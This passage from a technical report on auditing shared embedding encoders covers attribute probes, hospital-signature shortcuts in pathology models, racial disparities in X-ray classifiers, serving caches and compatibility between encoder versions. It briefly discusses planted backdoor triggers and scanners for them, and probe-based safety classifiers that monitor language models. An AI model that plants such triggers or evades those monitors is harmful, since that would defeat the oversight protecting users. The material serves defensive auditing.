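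An auditor can't test for an attribute by deleting a direction when no single direction encodes it. In the two-hospital example, the hospital depends on whether e₁ and e₂ have the same sign, so a linear probe gives the auditor no direction to delete. The auditor can instead flip the sign of e₂, which turns the embedding of a North patient into that of a South patient with the same lungs. Head A's score stays the same and head B's changes by one point. With real data, the nearest equivalent is to change the input. For example, a laboratory can scan one slide on two machines, pass both images through the encoder and compare the head's outputs. Nobody can do this for race or age, which is partly why disputes about them last so long.

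A change that isn't statistically significant is not enough to conclude that a head doesn't use an attribute, because a small sample can hide a large effect. Askari and Golnari used equivalence tests for their privacy results. They counted a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole 95% interval lay within a margin of ±0.1, along with a similar condition on how much variance the attribute explained. An auditor can test a head's output the same way, for example by setting the margin at the largest acceptable change in predicted risk for any group.

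### Making the attribute predict the label

The third test doesn't require access to a consumer's head. The auditor trains new heads on data in which the attribute and the label go together, then tests them on data in which they don't. In an invented example, 400 tissue images come equally from hospitals A and B, and half show a tumour.

| Training set | Tumour, A | Normal, A | Tumour, B | Normal, B | Correlation |
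|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Skewed | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0.5 |
| Fully confounded | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1 |

The number of tumours and the number of images from each hospital stay the same, so only the pairing of tumours with hospitals changes. The test set has equal numbers in all four groups. As the correlation rises, a head that relies on the tissue keeps its accuracy, while the accuracy of a head that relies on the hospital falls to 50%.

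In the fully confounded set, tissue and hospital predict the labels equally well, so a head uses whichever is easier to separate in the embedding. The test therefore measures how strongly the embedding favors using hospital as a shortcut. It doesn't show that any particular downstream system does so, because a system trained on balanced data may have a good head even on a poor encoder.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

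Researchers have applied all these ideas to pathology encoders, which turn microscope images of tissue into vectors. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, this leaves a subtle signature on every slide that is medically irrelevant but that AI models can detect. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases, a head can predict cancer from that hospital's signature.

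In January 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure this risk. They took 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. The index is the ratio of two totals:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

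An index above 1 means that cancer type influences which embeddings are close together more than medical centre does. With these data, the index could range from about 0.25 to 4. Of the ten encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The index describes only the embeddings, so de Jong and colleagues also studied the mistakes of a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. They traced which neighbours had caused each mistake, using two cancer types with data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so this classifier, at least, was clearly using the centre signature.

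The ratio has a weakness, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre adds to both totals and pulls the result towards 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB, whose version of the index leaves such neighbours out. It counts only those that match on one property:

RI = same tissue, other centre / (same tissue, other centre + other tissue, same centre)

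Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 22 share both properties, 8 share only the tissue class, 18 share only the centre and 2 share neither. The older index divides the number that share the tissue class by the number that share the centre, which gives 30 / 40 = 0.75. The newer index considers only neighbours that share exactly one property, and gives the fraction of them that share the tissue class, 8 / 26 ≈ 0.31. It runs from 0 to 1 and is balanced at 0.5, so its values aren't directly comparable with Virchow2's 1.2.

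PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes from 34 centres, and Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 encoders they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that encoders trained on more data tended to do better. BIFOLD reports that a reader could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a head confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the head had associated with healthy tissue. Retraining can help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher index for every encoder fine-tuned in the study.

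### From neighbours to shortcuts

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, July 2026) tested whether these measures predict what heads do, using 20 encoders and three of PathoROB's benchmarks. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from two centres, Grisi and colleagues found that PathoROB's index used only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the encoder. The other patches had no neighbours of either type that the index counts.

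Their alternative gives every patch a score. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from another centre, and let s be the average distance to them. They do the same for the five nearest patches with a different tissue class from the same centre, and call that average o. The margin is

(o − s) / (o + s)

If s is 0.2 and o is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, so tissue matters more than centre for this patch. A negative margin would mean that centre matters more.

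| Encoder | 2025 index (de Jong and colleagues) | PathoROB's index on Camelyon (Grisi and colleagues) | Median margin on Camelyon | Patches with a margin of 0 or less | Accuracy of reading the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.751 | 0.16 | 22.1% | 94.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% | 98.6% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% | 99.9% |
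| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.009 | −0.20 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% | 99.9% |

The last column shows why a probe score alone can be misleading. A probe can predict the centre from Virchow2's embeddings almost as well as from Phikon's, but the two encoders arrange their patches very differently. Even with Virchow2, a minority of patches lie closer to a different tissue type from the same centre than to the same tissue type from the other centre.

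Grisi and colleagues then trained linear heads on sets in which the correlation between tissue and centre rose in steps from 0 to 1. They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is therefore a 100% loss, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 is a loss of about a third.

Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 on the three benchmarks when the test images came from centres represented in training, and 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77 when they came from new centres. For two of the three benchmarks, the margins and the first set of head tests used the same images, which may inflate the first set of correlations. The correlations for new centres are weaker partly because a head can fail at a new centre for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

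The margin didn't predict the losses much better than PathoROB's index, whose correlations for known centres were 0.86 to 0.92. On Camelyon, a simple probe's accuracy at identifying the centre also ranked the encoders in almost the same order as the margin did (a correlation of −0.94). So small differences in probe accuracy near 100% can be informative when an auditor compares many encoders on the same data. The margin's main advantage is that it identifies which patches are at risk.

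The relationship was less consistent in a test of four encoders that each summarise a whole slide. MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin and lost 6.5% of its accuracy above chance, while PRISM had a clearly positive margin and lost 7.8%. Four encoders are too few to overturn the main result, but a provider shouldn't treat a good margin as a guarantee.

A strong signature doesn't always do visible damage either. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested heads for colorectal tumours on centres left out of their training. AUROC changed by between −0.70% and +0.20%. The task was easy, with AUROCs of at least 0.990 before the change, so the heads could gain little by relying on anything but the tissue. Sensitivity, the share of tumours they detected, changed more than the other measures. An auditor needs results for the consumer's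 actual task, preferably at the threshold it uses.

### Race in chest X-rays

Hospital signatures are a fairly clear case because researchers can balance the data and trace the errors, but race is harder. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which clinicians cannot do. The models succeeded even when the images were heavily corrupted. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) notes that the number of pixels in each shade of grey was enough to identify race, without any information about shapes.

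Other researchers had found that X-ray classifiers wrongly cleared sick patients more often when the patients were Black, female or young. Together, the two findings suggested that disease classifiers were using race as a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues disputed this. After accounting for other factors, they found small differences between racial groups in classifiers' internal vectors, but the differences were about as large in a model trained on ordinary photographs, so training on disease had apparently added little information about race. The differences were larger in a foundation model, the kind of encoder that consumers share.

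The two sides also disagreed about the errors. Black and white patients in a dataset may differ in age, how common each disease is and how the hospital took their X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that Glocker and colleagues found that the disparities tend to disappear once researchers account for such factors. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, summarise the findings more cautiously, saying that resampling the test patients reduced some of the differences.

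Lotfinia and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence. They trained 117 linear heads to detect 13 findings from the frozen embeddings of nine encoders, and tested them at two American hospitals that record race. They analysed each hospital separately because the racial groups were unevenly split between the two. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from one hospital, and most of the Asian patients came from the other. Pooling the data could easily have made a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races.

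Within each hospital, none of the 117 heads had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But 107 had a significant difference in false alarm rates at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 heads did, with a median of 6. Some of the groups were small, so the AUROC result doesn't prove that the heads rank patients equally well in every group.

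Head B shows this pattern, with higher scores overall for one group. The comparison of errors can't distinguish a head that adds a fixed amount for patients of one race from a head that ignores race and responds to other illnesses that are more common in that group, because both would produce the pattern.

The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with 22 encoders they had trained, some on racially balanced data, and with one encoder whose weights were random. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on anything an encoder learns about race in training. The heads could still be using race, because the shades of grey in an image reveal it and a random encoder can pass those on.

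Settling the question would require varying the racial information in these embeddings and measuring the effect on the heads, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not do. The false alarms matter to patients whatever their cause. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains a model, and their results with racially balanced data are a good reason to doubt that a new encoder would solve the problem.

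### What Meta's two tests measure

Companies that share embeddings already test whether downstream systems use them, but for a different purpose. Zheng and colleagues describe two such tests at Meta. Before these tests existed, engineers who wanted to test a new user encoder had to deploy it, record its embeddings until they had enough training data, and then retrain a ranker. The whole process could take several days.

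The first test, CoEval, attaches the frozen encoder to a copy of a consumer's ranker. The copy trains on the ranker's own data, with the embedding as an extra input. Engineers compare its prediction error with that of a ranker trained without the embedding:

ΔNE = NE with the embedding − NE without it

Normalised entropy (NE) is an error measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, so a negative ΔNE means the embedding helped. Zheng and colleagues report that CoEval's results match those of the full procedure and take less than half the time to produce.

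The second test, User Tower Zero-Out, replaces every number in the embedding with zero and measures how much the error rises. It runs inside the larger network used to train the encoder, so it doesn't involve a consumer's ranker. A vector of zeros may also be unlike any embedding the network received in training, in which case part of the rise comes from the unfamiliar input.

Both tests give one figure for the whole vector. On one product surface, Meta's embeddings reduced the error for the most important prediction by 0.21%. The figure would be the same whether that gain came from information about users' hobbies, their daily routine or a recent pregnancy. Meta also ranks embeddings by their importance among a ranker's inputs, but this too treats each embedding as a unit.

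The average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an embedding makes predictions 5% worse for the 1% of users who have recently been bereaved and 0.2% better for everyone else. If all users start with the same error, the average still improves by about 0.15%, so the embedding passes a check based on the average.

An auditor could adapt CoEval to a single attribute with little extra engineering. The auditor would train one copy of the ranker on the original embeddings and another on embeddings with the attribute removed, then compare the copies' errors and what they recommend to each group. A small difference could be misleading, because the second copy might recover the attribute from the ranker's other inputs. Testing the live ranker without retraining it avoids that problem and shows how it currently behaves.

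### Whether consumers of one encoder fail the same people

If many heads use the same feature of a shared embedding, they may all make the same mistake about the same person. If one lender wrongly rejects someone, that person can apply to another, but this is little help if both lenders depend on the same vector.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from one pool of applicants, each using either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, the firms can end up with worse hires overall when both adopt it. An applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no independent second opinion. Unlike these firms, which share a finished ranking, systems that use the same embedding share only an input and train their own heads for their own tasks.

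*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested the idea on data by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent. Suppose three systems each wrongly reject 10% of the same 10,000 people. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject about 10 people. If all three actually wrongly reject 200, the ratio is 20.

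Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio in their experiments. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how each system adapted the model to its task. The second finding applies to a shared encoder, and it doesn't support a general claim that sharing one makes downstream systems fail the same people.

A high ratio can also occur because some people are hard for any system to classify, perhaps because their X-ray is blurred or their purchase history is short. The auditor should therefore train heads for the same tasks on several different encoders and count the shared failures again. If every system still fails on 180 of the 200 people, the shared encoder accounts for few of the failures.

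Recent measurements suggest that this comparison matters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a company or architecture had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. These were complete language models, not heads on an embedding, so the figures don't carry over directly.

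The X-ray results suggest the same for groups. At the hospital where 107 of 117 heads had unequal false-alarm rates, those heads used nine different encoders. Consumers there would have faced much the same problem if each had chosen its own encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues compared groups, so their figures can't show whether the heads failed the same individuals.

The claim is stronger for faults that begin in the encoder. If an update damages the embeddings of users with short histories, every consumer receives the damaged vectors at once. Zheng and colleagues cite this as one reason to run many specialised encoders, since a fault in one then does not affect the others. Consumers can still respond differently to the same bad vector. For example, the planted trigger endangered only heads that had a class for the attacker's target.

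## Checking under latency, caching and version limits

The tests described so far can run in a laboratory, where the auditor has the encoder, the inputs and the embeddings. A live system rarely has all three in one place. A ranker has a fraction of a second to answer, and the embedding it uses may be a shortened copy that another service computed yesterday with an older encoder. The auditor has to choose where in the system to run each check, and to confirm that the vectors consumers receive match the ones tested in the laboratory.

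### The route from computation to use

YouTube's TokenMinds computes user embeddings outside the serving path, the steps between a live request and its answer. When a ranker needs an embedding, a data service looks for an unexpired copy in a key-value cache, a large table indexed by user ID. If there is one, the ranker gets it immediately. Otherwise, a second service reads the user's latest watch history, runs the encoder and writes a new embedding to the cache. Liu and colleagues report that this takes about 339 milliseconds per user, but rankers don't wait for it.

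The system refreshes vectors every 24 hours, and 96.4% of its 1.44 million reads per second find a valid copy. About 52,000 reads per second fail to find one, probably often for people who seldom visit. An auditor should find out what the ranker uses when this happens, because a default vector could make its predictions worse for those people.

Meta's Mosaic delivers vectors to rankers by several routes, because its encoders differ in size and in how quickly their outputs go out of date. Some encoders run online, on CPUs or GPUs, and a cache keeps their results for two hours. Others, especially the large ones trained jointly with a copy of a ranker, run in regular batches over all users and write to permanent storage. All the routes use the same vector format, so a ranker can combine a vector computed moments ago with one that is nearly two hours old and another from the last batch.

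Zheng and colleagues cut GPU use by 56% with faster code, and adding the cache brought the total reduction to 79%. The cache therefore removed about half of the remaining GPU use. A check that needed a freshly computed vector for every request would lose that saving.

An auditor can run checks at four points on these routes.

| Point | What the check can use | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
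| Before release | Encoder weights, chosen inputs, labels and plenty of time | Named attributes, unnamed features, planted triggers | Faults that arise in storage and serving |
| When a service writes the vector | One person's input, the new vector and the encoder version | Damaged vectors, suspicious inputs, wrong versions | How any consumer uses the vector |
| When a ranker reads the vector | The stored vector, its age and version, the ranker's other inputs | Expired or mismatched vectors | Whether the vector fits the input behind it |
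| Later, on logged samples | Vectors, consumers' outputs and eventually the true outcomes | Who bears the errors | Anything in time to prevent it |

The write step is the last point where the input and the vector are sure to be available together. Trigger detectors such as DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense compare the two, so on a route like YouTube's they have to run at or before that step.

A ranker that reads a cached vector may not have the history that produced it. Even if it can look up the user's history, the user may have watched ten more videos since the vector was cached, and the encoder would now return a different one. A log of what rankers read is therefore not enough to investigate a complaint. The provider also has to record, when it writes each sampled vector, which events went into it and in what order. The order matters because faults in Meta's logs sometimes put users' actions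 out of sequence, and Zheng and colleagues had to enforce the right sequence before training.

### What the arithmetic costs

A linear probe on an embedding of 256 numbers takes 256 multiply-adds. The encoder of an SAE with 1,024 latents takes 256 for each latent, or 262,144 in total. Running each once for each of a billion users takes about 2.6 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds for the probe and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for the SAE.

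A data-centre GPU can do more than 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second at its peak, so even the SAE needs only seconds of arithmetic. Reading the vectors takes longer, because at four bytes per number they fill about a terabyte, which takes 17 minutes to read at a gigabyte per second. Computing a billion embeddings with the encoder one after another, at 339 milliseconds each, would take almost 11 years, though in practice a provider runs many at once.

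The other parts of an audit take more resources than the arithmetic. The figures below are based on invented but plausible assumptions, except for YouTube's traffic and Meta's timing.

| Task | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling an attribute that one person in 500 has | Once per attribute | 100,000 people to find 200 cases, or about 1,700 hours at a minute each |
| Naming 1,024 latents with a language model | Once per dictionary | About 10 million tokens, at 20 histories of 500 tokens per latent |
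| Reviewing the names by hand | Once per dictionary | 17 hours at a minute each |
| Logging every vector that YouTube's rankers read | Continuously | About 570 terabytes a day |
| Logging one read in 10,000 | Continuously | About 57 gigabytes a day |
| An extra network call when a ranker reads a vector | Every read | About half a millisecond within a data centre |
| Deploying an encoder, logging its vectors and retraining a consumer | Every consumer, for each change tested | Up to several days at Meta |

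Naming latents with a language model is manageable because it happens once per latent, not once per user. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to name groups of books that a recommender had placed together, and they describe the step as lightweight. Logging is also manageable, since recording one read in 10,000 still yields 12 million vectors a day.

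The network call is a problem only for checks at read time. An ordinary processor could run the linear probe thousands of times in half a millisecond, so almost all the delay comes from the call. A provider can avoid the call by running the probe when it writes the vector and storing the result in the same entry. The probe then also runs far less often, because the refresh service normally computes each vector once, while YouTube's rankers make about 124 billion reads a day.

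A shortage of labels is usually what limits testing whether the embedding reveals an attribute, while testing whether consumers use the attribute is limited by access to their models and the time to retrain them. Retraining each of ten consumers once with each of five attributes removed takes fifty runs, plus ten for comparison. CoEval shortens each cycle, but somebody still has to run it for every consumer.

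Latency limits checking only when the provider wants to block or change an individual vector before a ranker uses it. Most audit questions don't require this. For example, to learn whether an embedding reveals pregnancy, an auditor needs a few thousand people whose pregnancy status is known. Scoring the other billion users would add nothing to the answer, and it would create a table of who is probably pregnant, which could do more damage than the embedding.

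A provider that already runs an SAE on every vector could store the sparse code instead of the vector. Each active latent's index and activation together take eight bytes, so a code with 32 active latents takes 256 bytes, compared with 1,024 for the dense vector. Meehan and Pauwels (2026) point out in *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* that an existing PostgreSQL extension can search such codes directly.

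But consumers would lose whatever the SAE leaves out. Vančura and colleagues measured this loss on a book recommender, using a score that is higher when the right books are ranked near the top. The score was 0.489 with the original embeddings and 0.436 after an SAE compressed them to 1,024 bytes per book. A recommender trained from the start to produce sparse vectors of that size scored 0.491. So a provider that wants readable codes without the loss has to retrain the encoder, or give consumers the dense vectors and the auditor the codes.

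### Probes already running in live systems

The best published measurements of the overhead of probes in live use come from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which use probes on their language models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. A language model computes internal vectors, called activations, for every token it processes. These probes reuse the activations, just as an embedding probe reuses a vector an encoder has already produced.

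*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with virtually no extra computation. In a worked example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads all 46 layers of an open model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. These figures count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. By the same count, encoding one user's embedding with the 1,024-latent SAE takes about 524,000 operations, about 1.4 times as many as probing a single token.

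A system built for Anthropic runs a probe on every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that these safeguards add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from Google DeepMind. The best probes performed about as well as language models prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate was lowest when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe's score was inconclusive, though the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

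These probes judge individual requests rather than finding out what an embedding encodes. The compute figures still apply because the arithmetic is the same, and the two-stage design also carries over. For example, a provider could run a test that takes little compute to catch unusual vectors at every write, and recompute only the flagged ones from the stored history. If the test flags one vector in a thousand, a billion daily writes lead to a million recomputations. At 339 milliseconds each, these take 94 hours of computing a day, or about four running at any time.

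Kramár and colleagues had more trouble with their probes' reliability than with their cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much, so they redesigned the probes to address both problems. A probe on user embeddings could fail in a similar way if the auditor trains it on people with long histories but the live encoder uses only recent history.

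### How the served vector can differ

One of Mosaic's encoders trains on long histories, but the live service gives it shorter ones to save time. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut training histories at random to the lengths that occur in live use. An auditor should cut the audit data in the same way, because a trait that shows only in purchases from two years ago may be readable in the laboratory but absent from the served vector.

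In *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text encoders that represent each search query, shop or dish as a vector of 1,536 numbers. The training also makes the first 128 numbers, the first 256 and several longer prefixes usable as vectors on their own, much as a Matryoshka SAE does with its latents. Uber Eats search uses the first 256 numbers and quantises them, storing each as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number.

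| Stored form | Index size | Share of relevant results in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 numbers, 32-bit | 100% | 0.678 |
| 256 numbers, 32-bit | 16% | 0.676 |
| 256 numbers, 8-bit | 4% | 0.668 |

Even if truncation hardly changes the search results, the same attributes may no longer be readable. In the invented two-hospital example, identifying the hospital requires both numbers, e₁ and e₂. If the provider keeps only e₁, head A detects collapsed lungs as well as before, but no one can identify the hospital from the embedding. With another encoder, truncation could remove half the useful information and still leave the hospital identifiable.

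Truncation and quantisation can't add information, because the served vector is computed from the full one. A strong enough probe could learn from all 1,536 numbers anything that a probe can learn from the first 256. The auditor should therefore start with the largest version that any consumer receives. Uber's system keeps the full vectors available for ranking, so testing only the search index would be too narrow. Testing the smaller versions afterwards shows which consumers a leak reaches.

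This reasoning doesn't cover the forty interest codes that YouTube supplies with each embedding. A decoder produces them from the encoder's detailed output for the whole watch history, before the system condenses that output into one vector. Liu and colleagues credit the codes with preserving separate interests that a single vector would average away. A minor interest, such as fertility treatment, could therefore appear in the codes but be hard to find in the embedding. The codes need their own probes, and consumers that receive both codes and embeddings need a test on the two combined.

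How much quantisation matters depends on the size of its steps. With a step of s, the stored value of each number is off by at most s/2, so the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by at most

(s/2) × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₅₆|)

Suppose the numbers lie between −1 and 1 and the 8-bit format has 127 steps on each side of zero. The step size s is then about 0.0079. If every weight has a size of 0.1, rounding can change the probe's score by at most 0.10, and the typical change is about 0.004 because the rounding errors mostly cancel. An attribute spread over many numbers will easily survive this rounding. But if a single extreme value widens the range to ±10, the steps become ten times coarser, and an attribute that only slightly changes a few numbers may disappear.

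A stale vector describes the person as they were when it was computed, so a head may keep treating someone as a new parent or a resident of their old city until the next refresh. If a user deletes part of their history, the cached vector can still reflect what they deleted. The delay may be two hours for a cached Mosaic vector, but the auditor needs to measure it for each route, including the batch routes.

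Old vectors remain sensitive after they expire. Liu and colleagues split the histories of 1,000 people into an older and a newer half and computed an embedding from each. A person's older embedding was among the ten nearest matches for their newer one about 80% to 83% of the time. When the histories were split by alternating videos instead, the nearest match was the right person 92% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the embedding captures lasting tastes. It also means that someone with an expired vector and a current one can often tell that they belong to the same person, even though the two were computed from different videos.

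### Testing the served vectors

The auditor can compare the two ends of the route by replaying a sample of live vectors.

1. Take a random sample of vectors exactly as a consumer receives them, with their timestamps and encoder versions. Include some from every route and some that were close to expiry.
2. Retrieve the inputs that the provider recorded when it wrote them, and run these through the same encoder version at full precision.
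3. Apply the same truncation and rounding to the results. They should match the served vectors, apart from tiny differences between processors.
4. If they don't match, change one thing at a time, such as the history length, the order of events or the encoder version, until they do.
5. Retrain the probes on the served vectors and compare their AUROCs with those from the audited vectors, using the same people in both.

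The last step needs retraining because an existing probe can fail on the served vectors simply because their scale has changed. Some systems, for instance, stretch every vector to length 1 after truncating it. A consumer who trains a new head can still use the information, but a probe with its old weights and threshold may miss it. An SAE trained on vectors of 1,536 numbers can't run on vectors of 256, so the auditor has to train another one for the shorter vectors.

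To judge whether a difference in AUROC is more than chance, the auditor can run a bootstrap, drawing the same people for both sets of vectors in each round and recording the difference. This gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate samples, because people who are hard to classify with one set of vectors are also hard to classify with the other.

A provider needs to repeat the replay after changes to the storage system, even if the encoder has not changed. It can also run a smaller replay continuously. Recomputing a few hundred vectors a day would expose a fault that affects every user but could easily miss one confined to a rare language or device.

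### Why old probes fail on a new encoder

A new encoder can arrange the same information differently. In the invented shopping example, suppose a retrained encoder rotates every point by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Dog owners move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), gardeners from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), cat owners from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) and video gamers from (0, −1) to (1, 0).

All the distances between shoppers are unchanged, so a consumer who trains a new head will do exactly as well as before. But the auditor's old latent for dog owners, which has weights (1, 0), now activates for gamers. Its name is wrong, and the auditor can't detect the mistake from the activations alone. An old linear probe for dog owners would also give dog owners and cat owners the same score, so an auditor could conclude that the new encoder no longer distinguishes the two.

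Real retraining also changes what can be recovered from the embeddings, as it did with Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' search encoders. The names given to SAE features don't last either, because training a new SAE produces a different dictionary even on the same vectors.

The auditor therefore needs new probes and dictionaries but can reuse the old labels, because a label describes a person and stays valid until the labelled attribute changes. If the provider has kept the labelled people's inputs, it can run them through the new encoder and retrain the probes in minutes. This makes a well-kept panel of labelled people the most valuable thing to keep between audits.

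Some encoders change too often for a full audit of every version. TokenMinds, for example, trains continuously on the latest day's data. Liu and colleagues gave consecutive daily versions the same histories for about 40,000 people, and the resulting embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.990 to 0.9999. They take this as a sign that consumers can switch versions smoothly.

These high similarities can still hide changes that matter to an audit. In another of their tests, two random users had an average similarity of 0.761. For vectors of length 1, the distance between two vectors is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so a similarity of 0.990 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a similarity of 0.761 to a distance of 0.69. At the lower end of the range, one day's training therefore moved a user about a fifth of the distance between two random users. If new parents differ from other people by 0.1 along some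 direction, a change of 0.14 could remove the difference or double it.

Small daily changes can also add up. At a similarity of 0.9999 the distance is only 0.014, but a hundred such steps in unrelated directions would produce a distance of about 0.14. The provider should compare each new version with the last one it audited, not only with yesterday's.

### Keeping old heads working

Retraining every consumer whenever the encoder changes is slow, so engineers have ways to avoid it. One is backward-compatible training, which teaches the new encoder f₂ to produce vectors that an existing head g₁ can still use:

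L = L_task(f₂) + λ × L_task(g₁ applied to f₂)

The first term encourages good performance by f₂ on its own training task. The second measures the errors that the old head, g₁, makes on the new vectors. The weights of g₁ stay fixed, so training can reduce this term only by changing the encoder. λ sets how much compatibility matters. A simpler version penalises the squared distance between each new vector and the old one for the same input.

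The other method is an adapter, a small model A that translates new vectors into the old arrangement. Engineers run a sample of inputs through both encoders and choose A to minimise

Σ ‖A f₂(X) − f₁(X)‖²

In the shopping example, the right adapter rotates the new vectors back by a quarter turn. This restores the old vectors exactly, so every old head, probe and latent works again. The reverse adapter can convert stored vectors to the new arrangement when the original inputs no longer exist. With real encoders, the translation is only approximate.

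Neither method preserves the result of an audit. Suppose an old encoder turned each X-ray into (e₁, 0), where e₁ records whether the lung had collapsed, and the new encoder keeps e₁ but puts the hospital in the second number. Head A reads only e₁, so its scores are identical under both encoders and the new one is compatible with it. A probe would have found nothing about the hospital in the old vectors, but it can read the hospital from the new ones without error. The same can happen with any linear head, because changes to a vector at right angles to the head's weights don't affect its scores.

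Penalising the distance to the old vectors limits such changes but does not prevent them. A difference of 0.01 that depends reliably on the hospital adds almost nothing to the squared distance, yet a probe can multiply it by a large weight and identify the hospital perfectly. An adapter has the same weakness. If its 256 × 256 matrix A is invertible, the translated vectors keep every attribute of the new ones, including those that could not be recovered from the old vectors.

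Compatibility may also help an attacker. Someone who trained a reader on leaked vectors from the old encoder can keep using it on vectors from a compatible new encoder. Tai's linear maps between EEG encoders had much the same effect, though nobody had designed those encoders to be compatible.

### Which tests to repeat before consumers migrate

The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed.

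| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Truncation, quantisation or cache settings | Replay of served vectors; probes on the new format; error rates at each consumer's threshold |
| Routine retraining of the same encoder | Probes on the labelled panel; comparison with the last audited version; a full audit if either moves beyond a margin set in advance |
| New architecture, starting weights or sources of training data | Everything: probes, conditional AUROC, several new SAEs, trigger scan and downstream tests |
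| Backward-compatible encoder or adapter | Everything, on the vectors that consumers will actually receive |
| New consumer, same encoder | Conditional AUROC for its task label and tests of its head |

Routine retraining can bring in poisoned data, so the trigger scan needs its own schedule if the provider trains every day. DECREE is quick enough to run on each release of a small image encoder. It can't scan encoders of user histories in its current form, so the provider has to rely more on provenance records for those.

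Downstream tests take the longest to repeat, and they are the most likely to find a problem that the probes miss. A new encoder can shift one group's scores without changing the AUROC within any group, so a consumer that keeps its old head should measure error rates at its current threshold before switching. A consumer that retrains its head should repeat the tests of use as well, since the new head may rely on information that the old one did not use.

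The provider also has to prevent the two versions from mixing. Ling and colleagues at Uber give the query encoder and the document encoder separate version IDs and a shared ID for the pair, because a query vector is meaningful only when compared with document vectors from the matching encoder. They check the shared ID before evaluating a model and rebuild the whole index bi-weekly. A provider of user embeddings can store a similar ID with every vector and record which IDs have passed an audit. A ranker can then reject a vector from an unaudited encoder by comparing two short numbers, without an extra network call.

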